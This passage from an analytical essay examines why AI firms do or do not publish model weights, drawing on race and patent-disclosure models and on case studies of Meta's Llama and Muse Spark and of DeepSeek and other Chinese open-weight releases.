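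A spillover is a loss to the player who gives it away, but it adds to total progress. The leader's release would add 6 to total progress, 2 to its own and 4 to the laggard's, even though it would reduce the leader's payoff by 2. In general, a player's release adds δ plus all of its spillovers to total progress. When this sum is positive for every player, total progress is highest if everyone opens, and it is lower in any equilibrium in which someone stays closed.

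Mladenovic and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source developors from some of its requirements and that the money saved could pay for research, but that such exemptions don't necessarily account for each developer's position in the race. In the example, an exemption that raised both players' δ from 2 to 3 would change neither choice, because the laggard already opens its model and the leader would need a δ of at least 4 to do so.

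The outcome with the most progress is not necessarily the best one. If both players open their models, the lead disappears, and in Armstrong and colleagues' race model, players who are tied take no precautions.

### What the model leaves out

In this race model, releasing an AI model never leads to an accident or an attack. The analysis can therefore show whether opening its model improves a player's relative position, but not whether the player should do it.

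Opening a model is also free, with no loss of subscription income. Players pay nothing to stay in the race and can't leave it. Each has a single model and moves once, so it can't publish an old model while keeping a new one private. The gains from each release are independent, so two nearly identical releases help a rival twice as much as one. Every player knows every number, although the paper suggests studying uncertainty about the gains in later work.

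The largest practical gap is that nobody has measured δ or Δ. Mladenovic and colleagues suggest measuring progress with public benchmarks, which could give players' rough positions. But estimating δ also requires knowing how much less progress a firm would have made without its release. Inferring the values from firms' behaviour would be circular, since a firm that opened its model would be assigned a large δ, which would then be used to explain why it opened. Testing the race model would require measuring outside contributions and copying by rivals, then using those measurements to predict whether a firm will open its next model.

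The observed pattern, in which laggards open their models and leaders keep theirs closed, can't be used to test the race model, because other economic models also produce it. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a developer chooses how open to make a general model that another firm will adapt, and the two bargain over how to split the revenue. Weaker models tend to be more open there too, although the two firms are partners and there is no race.

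### Rivals who can drop out

Long before anyone published a language model, economists and lawyers asked why a firm would reveal its research to competitors. They mostly studied patent races, in which several firms work towards the same invention and only one can get the patent. Many of their answers depend on costs that could make a competitor give up.

*Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System* (Lichtman, Baker and Kraus, 2000) gives an example in which the leader gains by publishing. Two firms must each spend 35 to continue a race for a patent worth 100. The leader has a 60% chance of winning and the laggard 40%, so they expect to make 25 and 5. If the leader publishes some of its results, the patent's value falls to 70, because a patent can't cover what the public already knows, and the laggard's chance of winning rises to 45%. The laggard can then expect to win 45% of 70, or 31.5, which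 is less than the 35 it would cost to continue, so it quits. The leader makes 70 − 35 = 35, up from the 25 it expected before publishing.

In the model of Mladenovic and colleagues, helping the laggard in this way could only hurt the leader, since no rival ever leaves. Lichtman and colleagues show that disclosure can also help the leader by correcting a laggard's mistake. In another of their examples, a laggard believes it has a 60% chance when it really has 20%. When the leader's publication shows the size of its lead, the laggard drops out.

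Results like these depend on a rival for whom staying in the race is barely worthwhile. That might be true of a small AI company if a free model undercut its sales, but it probably isn't true of a state that wants its own AI for military reasons.

Gill finds that a leader may publish good results and hide its best ones. Publishing shows that the leader is committed to the project, which can persuade the follower to quit, but very good results may help the follower too much. The leader keeps a wider range of results secret as spillovers increase. AI firms do something similar. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* gives the example of Google, which has released weaker open models alongside stronger closed ones.

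A firm can also make a rival quit by hiding a success. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018), two firms don't know whether the first stage of a project is possible. A firm that solves it early publishes and collects the reward for that stage. A firm that solves it later keeps quiet, because its rival has seen no success and may soon conclude that the problem can't be solved. A race model with a single move can't represent this dependence on timing.

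### Publishing to block a patent

Parchomovsky (2000) argued in *Publish or Perish* that a firm about to lose a patent race could publish its research to stop the leader from patenting the invention. The firm would then remain free to use what it had learned. This motive for publishing has no exact counterpart in AI.

Lichtman and colleagues doubted that this would happen often. In their model, publishing pays for the laggard when

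v > p(1 − α)x

where x is the value of the full patent, α is the fraction of that value left after publication, p is the laggard's chance of overtaking the leader, and v is what the laggard could earn from products that nobody can patent any longer. If publication would destroy 30 of a patent's value and the laggard still had a 20% chance of winning it, v would have to exceed 6. A laggard with a real chance of winning would be damaging its own prize. One with no chance had little to lose, but American law at the time favoured the first inventor and gave the leader a year to apply after the laggard published.

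A 2011 patent reform allowed a test of this idea. It gave priority to the first inventor to file, which put firms short of money at a disadvantage because they tend to file slowly. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (2022) compared changes in the number of scientific publications at these firms and at others. The cash-constrained firms published more after the reform, apparently to block competitors and prolong the race. This is better evidence of strategic disclosure by laggards than anything yet available for AI, though it concerns scientific papers and a motive created by patent law.

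A firm may publish its results just to prolong the race. Baker and Mezzetti (2005) point out in *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* that publication raises the standard an invention must meet, so a result that would have earned a patent before the publication may no longer qualify. A firm that needs time to catch up can benefit from this even if it wants the patent for itself.

Publishing weights doesn't stop a rival from selling a better model. It may force the rival to improve its model before customers will pay for it, but only if the open model is a good substitute.

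### Whether a release makes rivals work harder

Mladenovic and colleagues assume that each player's own research, d, stays the same whatever others publish. If a release changed how much research rivals did, it could reverse the leader's decision. In the two-player example, opening shrinks the leader's lead by 2 points. If the laggard reacted by cutting its own research by more than 2 points, the leader would do better to open.

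*Some like it free* describes how, when an innovator shares its technology, rivals may wait and imitate it instead of investing in their own research, which relieves the pressure on the innovator. In De Fraja's 1993 model, as Gill summarises it, however, the loser of the race also benefits from the invention, so a firm may share what it knows to encourage its rival to invest more.

Work from 2026 is similarly divided. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) reports that Kocourek and Kováč identify conditions under which announcing a breakthrough discourages a rival, and that Shao and colleagues find that firms announce milestones when this effect prevails. An announcement can also encourage a rival by proving that the breakthrough is possible. Ding suggests that news of progress gives a rival reason to hurry if it thinks it can still catch up, but reason to stop if the lead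 looks unbeatable.

Ding's own model is about safety warnings. A laboratory finds proof that its AI has a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish that proof. A warning helps defenders prepare, but a competitor can also take it as a hint that the laboratory has made progress. Advanced laboratories have more to lose if the competitor speeds up, so they publish less often. In one numerical illustration, 18% of advanced laboratories with such a finding publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the competitor speeds up after 61% of public warnings. If laboratories can also warn defenders confidentially, that figure falls to 8%.

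These percentages come from assumed values, and real evidence is scarce. Ding cites OpenAI's report that it started a concentrated effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. In this single episode, a laboratory hurried in response to much less information than a set of weights would provide.

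### Sharing more than once

A release today also affects what a firm can earn from its next model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) includes this effect in a two-period model, in which an established developer sells access to a firm that builds products on its AI. Greater openness makes the AI easier to adapt, which increases use in the first period, but it also helps a new competitor bid for the same customer in the second. If the developer opens fully in the first period, it loses the customer even if it matches the competitor's low fee. In the second period it opens as far as it can, because it faces no later competition. Firms that expect to release many more models are in a position more like the developer's in the first period.

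*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) models a race with no fixed end, in which each player decides every round whether to share its work. Sharing speeds up the player's own progress and adds to a common pool of knowledge. Each player benefits from the pool and from its own capability, and loses ξ for each unit of its rivals' capability.

Young states conditions under which there is an equilibrium where everyone always shares. Two of them put limits on ξ:

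λα/D ≤ ξ < μ(β − γ)

On the left, λ is the value of a player's own capability, α is the rate at which its resources produce more of it, and D is the weight that players give to the next round. On the right, μ is the value of the pool, β is how fast sharing adds to it, and γ is how much sharing speeds up the sharer. Fear of rivals must be strong enough to make punishment effective but not so strong that it outweighs the benefits of the pool. If the left side is at least as large as the right, no value of ξ meets both requirements. A further condition limits the cost of verification.

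The proof is only a sketch. It doesn't derive the upper limit, and it relies on a theorem for games in which all players can see what the others have done, whereas audits in Young's model miss cheating one time in five. The conditions are better read as a list of what cooperation might need than as an established result.

Repetition encourages sharing in Young's race because players value shared knowledge for its own sake. In the two-player race above, they care only about the gap between them. The leader can guarantee itself a lead of at least 2 in every round by staying closed but would have no lead if both opened, so no threat about future rounds could persuade it to share.

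Young also proposes a consortium whose members would share weights with one another but not with the public. Full members might need at least 20% of the computing capacity of the leading laboratories and 80% of the best benchmark performance. A member would lose access to the shared weights within 72 hours of a confirmed violation of the rules. A publisher of open weights can't punish a rival this way, because anyone can download the next release.

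## Why Meta gave Llama away and later withheld a model

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, gave away the weights of its Llama models from 2023 to 2025. It kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private in April 2026, then published the weights of a later version in October. Meta's models trailed the best closed ones for most of this time, so the rule that leaders close their models and laggards open them doesn't explain all three decisions.

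### From Llama to Muse Spark

Meta offered the first Llama to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights publicly. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 under a licence that let most companies use it commercially for free. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which included Meta's largest rivals, had to ask Meta for permission. By the time Meta released its Llama 3 models in April and July 2024, Llama had mostly caught up with closed models in speed and accuracy, according to Fortune (2024).

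Llama didn't keep up with competing models. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, and Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) describes the Llama family's reception among users and in independent rankings as middling. Meta set up a new laboratory and hired expensive researchers to run it. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it opened.

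The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, appeared on 8 April 2026. People could use it in Meta's apps, and selected partners could connect their software to it in a private preview, but nobody could download it. Fortune (2026) pointed out that this made Muse Spark even more proprietary than the models Meta's rivals sold. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

On 10 August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, which is small enough for a computer with one graphics card, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). A much larger model, Muse Spark Open, followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters and a licence with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

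Meanwhile, on 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify and sell the software, with fewer restrictions than Llama's licence. OpenAI kept its best models closed, including GPT-5, which it launched two days later.

### What a firm can earn from a free model

Meta makes its money from advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Meta needs AI to run its apps, so it gains if AI becomes cheap. A free model also limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge. Economists call this strategy commoditising a complement, which means driving down the price of something people use alongside the product a firm sells.

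In the two-firm game at the start, releasing a model cost its owner subscription income, but Meta had almost none to lose. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, recalls that Zuckerberg argued in July 2024 that closed providers would undercut their own revenue by releasing their models, but Meta would not. Meta was also training Llama for its own products, so it would have paid most of the cost anyway.

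A free model also attracts outside developers. Within weeks of the first Llama, university researchers had used it to build Alpaca and Vicuna, which performed better than the original. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) likens this to outsourcing, since a firm that opens its model leaves part of the work to others. But outside developers don't have to give anything back, and rivals can learn from whatever they publish.

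Zuckerberg also wanted Llama to become an industry standard. In his July 2024 essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he recalled that Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data centre designs, which suppliers then adopted. He also wanted to prevent a competitor from controlling the leading AI model, because Meta would then have to build on that company's terms, as it already does with apps on Apple's phones. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing for Open Source AI* reports that his experience with Apple was a major reason for his position.

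An open model needs successors to remain a standard, so it mattered that Zuckerberg spoke of staying open for generation after generation, though he could not bind Meta to that. In April 2026, developers who had built on Llama still had the old weights, but Meta's new model was closed to them. This illustrates Bostrom's objection to early openness, that a developer can stop being open whenever it likes.

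These motives fit OpenAI less well because it sells access to its models. By publishing gpt-oss, it lost only those customers who needed nothing better, and some of them could already have switched to free Chinese models. In return, it could attract developers who might later pay for a stronger model.

### Harvest, Defend and Dominate

A firm's choice of how much to open its model also depends on what it charges. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, by Fasheng Xu and colleagues, models openness and pricing over two periods. In the paper, the incumbent is the established developer, the deployer is the firm that builds products on the incumbent's AI, and the entrant is the competitor that arrives in the second period.

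The incumbent starts by choosing a high or a low fee, w, for each unit of use, and a level of openness, η. The deployer then decides how much effort, Q, to put into adapting the model. The units are chosen so that Q is also how much people use the product. Adapting it costs cQ²/(1 + η), and each unit of use earns the deployer r before it pays the fee. Its best choice is

Q = (1 + η)(r − w)/(2c)

so greater openness and a lower fee both increase use.

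By the second period the deployer has experience with the incumbent's model, which divides the cost of adapting it further by 1 + kQ. The number k measures how much the deployer learns that is useful only with that model. Whatever the incumbent made public also helps the deployer adapt the entrant's model, dividing that cost by 1 + η. Both developers now charge the low fee and open fully. The deployer therefore stays with the incumbent if

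kQ ≥ η

In other words, the incumbent can keep its customer only if private experience is worth at least as much as public information. It has three strategies to choose from:

- Harvest: charge the high fee, open fully and lose the deployer in the second period.
- Defend: charge the high fee and restrict openness enough to keep the deployer.
- Dominate: charge the low fee, so that the deployer uses the model more and learns more. The incumbent can then open further without losing it.

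Xu and colleagues illustrate this with r = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5. Their formulas give these results:

| Learning, k | Best strategy | First fee | First openness | First-period use | Second-period use | Incumbent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | 14.1, with the entrant | 7.8 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
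| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | 12.9 | 9.0 |

When learning is weak, the incumbent would have to close its model almost completely to keep the deployer, so it earns more by selling as much as it can now. Once k passes about 0.19, the second-period income is worth protecting, and openness drops sharply. It then rises slowly, because stronger learning offsets more public information. Above about 0.24, the extra experience gained by charging a low fee is worth more than the lost fee income, so openness jumps. The rows describe markets with different values of k, not stages in the life of one firm.

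If a law requires full openness, the incumbent loses the deployer whatever it charges, in the range of k that the model covers, so it has no reason to offer a low fee. A firm that would have chosen Harvest changes nothing. A firm that would have chosen Defend opens up at the same fee, and welfare, the sum of all profits and users' benefits, rises. But a firm that would have chosen Dominate raises its fee from 0.5 to 2.5. At k = 0.26, first-period use falls from 5.4 to 3.1, second-period use rises only from 13.6 to 14.1, and welfare falls from 159 to 154. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

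In this example the trap is small. It exists only for k between about 0.257 and 0.267, where the model's range ends, and it lowers welfare by at most 9%. At k = 0.2 the same law raises welfare from 56 to 154. A regulator who didn't know k would have more reason to pass the law than to reject it. The trap can also disappear if experience with one model helps the deployer adapt another. A more worrying limitation for a regulator is that the calculation holds the quality of the underlying AI model fixed, so a developer can't respond to the law by spending less on its next one.

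### Penalties and the legal meaning of "open source"

A developer can also refuse to open its model and accept the consequences. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, allow for this in another version of the bargaining model mentioned in the previous section. A regulator decides how open a model must be, on a scale from 0 to 1, to count as open source. A developer below that threshold pays a penalty, which could be the cost of legal duties from which open-source models are exempt. The developer meets the threshold only if the penalty is larger than

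threshold × [initial performance + final performance × (revenue share − reputation gain − hosting cost)]

The formula includes initial performance because documenting and releasing a better model costs more. The revenue share is what the developer would earn from a closed model, per unit of final performance. By opening the model, the developer gives up some of that revenue but gains a reputation and passes hosting costs to users. The formula somewhat overstates the penalty needed, because it assumes that a closed model ends up performing as well as an open one, even though a specialist firm in the same economic model can't improve a fully closed model at all.

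A stricter definition of openness or a better AI model raises the penalty needed to make the developer open its model. If the penalty is too low, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the penalty as a business expense, which leaves both firms worse off. If the penalty and the openness threshold are both very high, the developer withdraws its model from the market.

Qiu and colleagues find that when the model is weak, some regulations leave both the developer and the specialist better off. The specialist improves the opened model, so the firms have more revenue to divide, and the threat of a penalty changes the bargain enough that the developer gains too. When the model is strong, a stricter threshold still improves the final product, but the specialist gains at the developer's expense.

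Governments define "open source" differently. The European Union's AI Act denies its open-source exemption to models that firms charge for, while Singapore's definition includes everything needed to retrain a model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition for software, objected in July 2023 that Llama 2 wasn't open source because Meta restricted its use. The commercial limits on Muse Spark Open would probably disqualify it too. By Qiu and colleagues' reasoning, an exemption is more likely to influence the licence of a small model such as Muse Glimmer than that of a model Meta could sell.

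### Which explanation fits Meta

A firm's position in the race explains why Meta released Llama better than it explains why Meta withheld Muse Spark. Three months after that decision, an updated version of Muse Spark still trailed the best Anthropic and OpenAI models on one coding measure, according to Fortune (2026). Zuckerberg's defence of distillation, quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), also suggests that Meta was behind, because distillation mostly helps firms that trail. In a race with three or more players, a firm in the middle can keep its model closed, but without measurements of the spillovers the theory fits almost any choice Meta might have made.

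Qiu and colleagues' model suggests that Meta closed Muse Spark because it was finally good enough to sell without outside help. That fits Meta's decision to withhold it in April, but not its decision to publish a later version in October. The explanation fits both decisions if "good enough" means compared with free alternatives. By August, Reuters was reporting that Chinese open-weight models rivalled the top American systems, so Meta had less income to protect by withholding its own.

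Safety, Zuckerberg's stated reason for caution, may explain some of the delay, but it doesn't easily explain why Meta withheld the April model and then released its successor. Nolan notes that Zuckerberg had already said in 2024 that a large enough change in capabilities might make openness unsafe. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and reported that it met the company's thresholds for release. But if the April model was too dangerous to publish, its successor should have been at least as worrying, and anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away.

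Meta's sequence of open, closed and open does not match Harvest, Defend and Dominate in detail. Harvest requires a high fee, but Llama was free to most users. Defend is a way to keep outside customers, and Muse Spark had very few in April. Meta's approach in October looks more like Dominate, with partial openness and a promise of low prices, but Xu and colleagues warn that differences in capability or marketing can produce the same pattern.

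The simplest explanation is that Meta withheld the model because it now had something to sell. It had no real business selling access to its models in 2024, but by April 2026 it was testing one with selected partners. In August, Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone* promised free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who wanted to pay for more computing. The October licence fits this explanation because it gives many developers free use while keeping the right to charge others. Still, Meta may only have wanted to try a new model in its own apps first. The Next Web (2026) reported that Meta presented the closure as temporary, and six months later Meta had published a version.

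Meta's shares rose 6% on the day Muse Spark appeared, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026). This doesn't show that investors approved of withholding the weights, since they may have welcomed a better model and cared little about whether its weights were released.

Meta's accounts and next decisions would provide better evidence. If income is the reason, the licence should charge companies that could compete with Meta's paid service, and Meta should keep its next model closed until a free substitute appears. If safety is the reason, the April model should have failed tests that the October one passed. To measure learning, Xu and colleagues propose giving teams different amounts of experience with one model, then setting them new tasks on that model and on a rival's. If experience cuts costs on the familiar model but not on the rival's,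 k is large and a developer has a reason to restrict openness.

### Llama and China's military

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Their system, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and to help with operational decisions. They had described it in a paper that June.

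Meta replied that any use by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its rules against military applications. It also called the role of a single, outdated American model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. Within days it announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

The episode shows that a licence can't control who uses published weights. It is much weaker evidence that Llama gave China's military an advantage. The researchers used a small model from 2023, their paper doesn't show that soldiers used the system, and by late 2024 Chinese companies were publishing capable models of their own. In July 2024, Zuckerberg had argued that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China, because Chinese spies could steal them, and that it would mainly hurt the United States and its allies.

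None of Meta's commercial reasons for releasing Llama depends on the military consequences. Meta gains from cheaper AI and outside developers whether or not a foreign army also benefits, so a release can be profitable for Meta but bad for its government.

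## DeepSeek and China's decision to publish weights

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, published the weights of its R1 model. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science at a small fraction of the price. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day. By the end of the year many of China's leading developers were publishing weights, and the government was promoting open-source AI in its national plans.

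### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek (2025) put R1 under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model, and invited people to "distill & commercialize freely". Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, note that the licence for its previous model, V3, released a month earlier, limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. DeepSeek also released six small models, which it made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's outputs, so Meta had helped a Chinese competitor by publishing Llama's weights.

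AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of one. A million tokens of output cost $2.19 with R1 and $60 with OpenAI's o1-preview, according to Taboga. Competition from other hosts would have stopped DeepSeek from charging much more.

R1's training cost is less certain. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) puts it at $294,000, but Taboga explains that this covers only the computing for a late stage of training. The underlying model cost about another $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. Even the total is far below the $79 million that Stanford's AI Index estimated for GPT-4. Most of these figures come from DeepSeek, though, and later analysts doubted them.

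Australia barred DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar rule in July. These narrow restrictions stop officials from sending data to a Chinese company, which officials who run the weights on a local server don't do anyway. In China, by contrast, at least 72 local government agencies had set up their own versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025, according to a report that Meinhardt and colleagues cite.

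### How publishing weights became common

DeepSeek wasn't the first Chinese company to publish weights. Alibaba released several Qwen models in 2024, but it limited some of them to research use. In April 2025 it published Qwen3 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, yet Baidu published Ernie 4.5 in June. Moonshot followed with Kimi K2 in July. Meinhardt and colleagues found that by December more than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing powerful models, and that 22 releases from five of them ranked above OpenAI's gpt-oss on a leaderboard where users vote for the better answer.

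The government had supported open-source technology in general terms since its 2017 AI plan, and it became more specific in 2025. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), published in July, calls for cross-border open-source communities and "the open flow of non-sensitive technology resources", a phrase that leaves room to withhold sensitive models. In August China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), promised incentives for open-source contributions and encouraged universities to count them towards students' credits and staff recognition. A companion plan for manufacturing, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, sets the goal of a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem.

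In a July speech in Shanghai, published as *Full text* (2026), President Xi Jinping urged countries to "encourage open source" and promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years.

### What firms chose and what the state directed

Firms appear to have moved before the government. R1 came out seven months before the State Council's policy, and Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that DeepSeek had little direct state support, if any. The policy offers support and incentives for open-source work but doesn't order any company to publish a model.

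The state has still made AI development cheaper. Provincial governments offer vouchers covering 20% to 50% of the cloud computing costs of training, state bodies have invested in Z.ai, and public universities train many of the engineers. But most of this helps a developer whether or not it publishes its weights, so it can't explain why so many firms publish. Support tied to openness would be better evidence that the state is directing firms to publish, and some local governments have begun to offer it.

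Some American analysts see open release as more deliberate. According to Kotasthane and colleagues, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes it as "a coherent doctrine" in which free models spread through Chinese factories and logistics firms, whose data then improves the next models. This gives Beijing a good reason to favor open weights, but it doesn't show that Beijing told anyone to publish them, and a factory could also generate such data with a cheap closed model. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) also found the tone on AI in the new Five-Year Plan "remarkably subdued", despite Chinese firms' success with low prices and open models.

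Kotasthane and colleagues suggest that Beijing may have seen the political value of a trend it didn't start and then encouraged it. Firms decide whether to release their weights, subject to any restrictions the state imposes. Whether the state will restrict releases is still open, since officials discussed limits on foreign access with leading developers in 2026.

### Why firms publish

**Limited chips.** American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese firms can buy. As Amit Kumar wrote in *The Hindu* in July 2026, a firm needs a fixed number of chips to train a model, but needs more chips as it serves more users. On this explanation, Chinese firms publish their weights because they don't have enough chips to serve users worldwide themselves. If it is correct, we should expect firms with few chips to publish weights and firms with plenty to sell access.

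Kotasthane and colleagues reject scarce computing as the explanation because Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud business, publishes more than anyone, and Meta published Llama without facing any export controls. They also cite reports of idle computing capacity in China. Their evidence shows that scarcity doesn't explain the whole industry, but it is weaker for small firms. Alibaba rents out computing, so it has a reason to publish that Moonshot lacks. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3, which shows that a small developer can run short of capacity. A firm in that position gives up less by publishing, because it couldn't have served all the customers who run its model elsewhere.

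Publishing a model can also be an inexpensive way for a firm to reach customers for its other products. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that open models increase demand for computing, which Alibaba sells. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, gave the example of a start-up that builds a legal assistant on Moonshot's model Kimi K2. If firms publish for this reason, those with other products to sell should publish the most.

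Alibaba fits well. Its cloud revenue grew 34% in the year to the September 2025 quarter, although that figure doesn't separate the effect of free Qwen models from general growth in AI demand. DeepSeek and Z.ai fit less well because they don't have large clouds of their own. Tsai himself has said that companies that only develop models struggle to make money from open ones.

Low training costs only partly explain why Chinese firms publish their weights. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese developer 01.AI, says that Chinese companies spend less than a tenth of what the top American companies spend on training. Lower costs make it easier for a firm to survive without much revenue. But the firm has already spent the training money when it decides whether to publish, so low costs don't explain why it would give up revenue it could have.

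**Prestige and influence.** DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that contributing to it earned respect. Mladenovic and colleagues count such respect as part of a publisher's own gain. A firm with this motive should publish its best work under a generous licence and explain its methods, as DeepSeek did with R1. But prestige alone does not explain why Baidu waited until 2025 to publish weights, when it could have earned the same respect in 2023.

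For the state, prestige means influence abroad. Daniels and Dohmen (2026), in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, argue that open models are becoming important to the soft power of both the United States and China. Xi's offers to developing countries fit this argument, and so does the decision by Singapore's national AI programme to build on Qwen3. Still, weights are a less selective diplomatic tool than training places, because Beijing can choose who gets a training place, but Americans can download the weights as easily as China's friends can.

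**Lowering American profits.** As with Llama, undercutting OpenAI and Anthropic can help a firm that is behind, even if the firm earns nothing itself. In 2023 Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter *Interconnected*, described open source as "a defensive business lever" of this kind. But if hurting American firms were the main aim, Chinese developers would presumably keep prices as low as they could. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times that of GLM-5.2.

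There is also a free-rider problem. If one Chinese firm gives up income to weaken American laboratories, all its Chinese competitors share the benefit. Each firm would rather let another bear the cost, unless it has its own reason to publish or the state pays it to.

**Competition inside China.** By early 2026 developers had registered 820 language models with the Chinese regulator. Tsai recalled that after DeepSeek's breakthrough, Alibaba's AI team cancelled its holidays and slept at the office until it had a competitive model. Kotasthane and colleagues argue that a price war among so many firms made open release the normal way to survive.

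A price war alone would lead firms to sell closed models cheaply, not to publish weights. Publishing makes sense once customers have a free substitute and withholding the weights protects little income. If this explanation is right, releases should spread soon after a strong free model appears, and licences should become looser. Both happened in 2025. Yang's change of mind at Moonshot is also consistent with this explanation. In March 2024 he said that it would probably be irrational for a leader to open its model and that laggards might do it instead. Moonshot published Kimi K2 sixteen months later, when DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models were already free.

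Domestic competition therefore explains the timing and spread of open release better than the other four explanations do. It doesn't explain why DeepSeek went first with such a generous licence, and Liang's account is the best evidence on that question. If competition drives open release, firms should publish less as the market shrinks to a few survivors, which can be tested. Kotasthane and colleagues expect gradual restrictions from about late 2028, once fewer firms remain, foreign developers depend on Chinese clouds, and other countries' open models are keeping prices down anyway.

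### How investors reacted

Taboga compared share prices around the releases of R1 and Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. He measured the change from the closing price on the first day of each window to the closing price on the last.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
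| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not available | −35.1% |

The American market fell by almost the same amount after R1 and after Kimi K3. Chipmakers lost the most after R1, because its reported costs led investors to think AI might need fewer chips. Kimi K3 was expensive to run, so it didn't raise the same concern. But it added another supplier of nearly the best models, and Chinese developers with little else to sell lost the most. Alibaba also publishes strong models, but it has income from its shopping and cloud businesses.

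Taboga doesn't claim that the releases caused these changes. Companies were reporting earnings during both windows, and in July investors were also reassessing chip stocks while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. He chose the windows using market commentary about when prices moved. The R1 window covers only one trading day's change and leaves out the first four days after the release, so it is bound to show a large fall. The July reaction also doesn't isolate the effect of open weights, because Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 but not yet released its weights.

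A broader study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026), finds a difference between open and closed releases, but in the bond market. Björkegren looked at 47 releases from late 2022 to August 2025, 23 of them open-weight, and tracked US government bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. A yield is the annual return investors get at the current price. Economists measure changes in yields in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

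He estimated how far yields moved from their usual trend on each day of the window, then added up the daily movements. Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The gap of 27 to 30 points is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but the rise around open releases is borderline (p = 0.04 to 0.08). When he pooled the open and closed releases, the effect nearly disappeared.

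The gap remained after several checks, including leaving out some releases and comparing the results with those for randomly chosen dates. But the 47 windows of 31 trading days fall within a period of only about 700 trading days, so an average day is in about two of them. The regression accounts for this overlap by assuming that the effects of different releases add up. Its estimates are also reliable only if release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bonds.

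Even if open releases raise yields, it isn't clear why. Investors may expect faster growth, or they may fear a catastrophe that would make saving pointless. Firms might also borrow more to build their own systems around a model they can download. Björkegren found no meaningful difference between Chinese and other open models, but his sample leaves out Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. His estimates are too imprecise to show whether open releases hurt American technology shares.

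### How many people use Chinese models

Nobody can count all the users of a model that runs on private computers. The available figures come from Hugging Face and OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose.

| Measure | Chinese share | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
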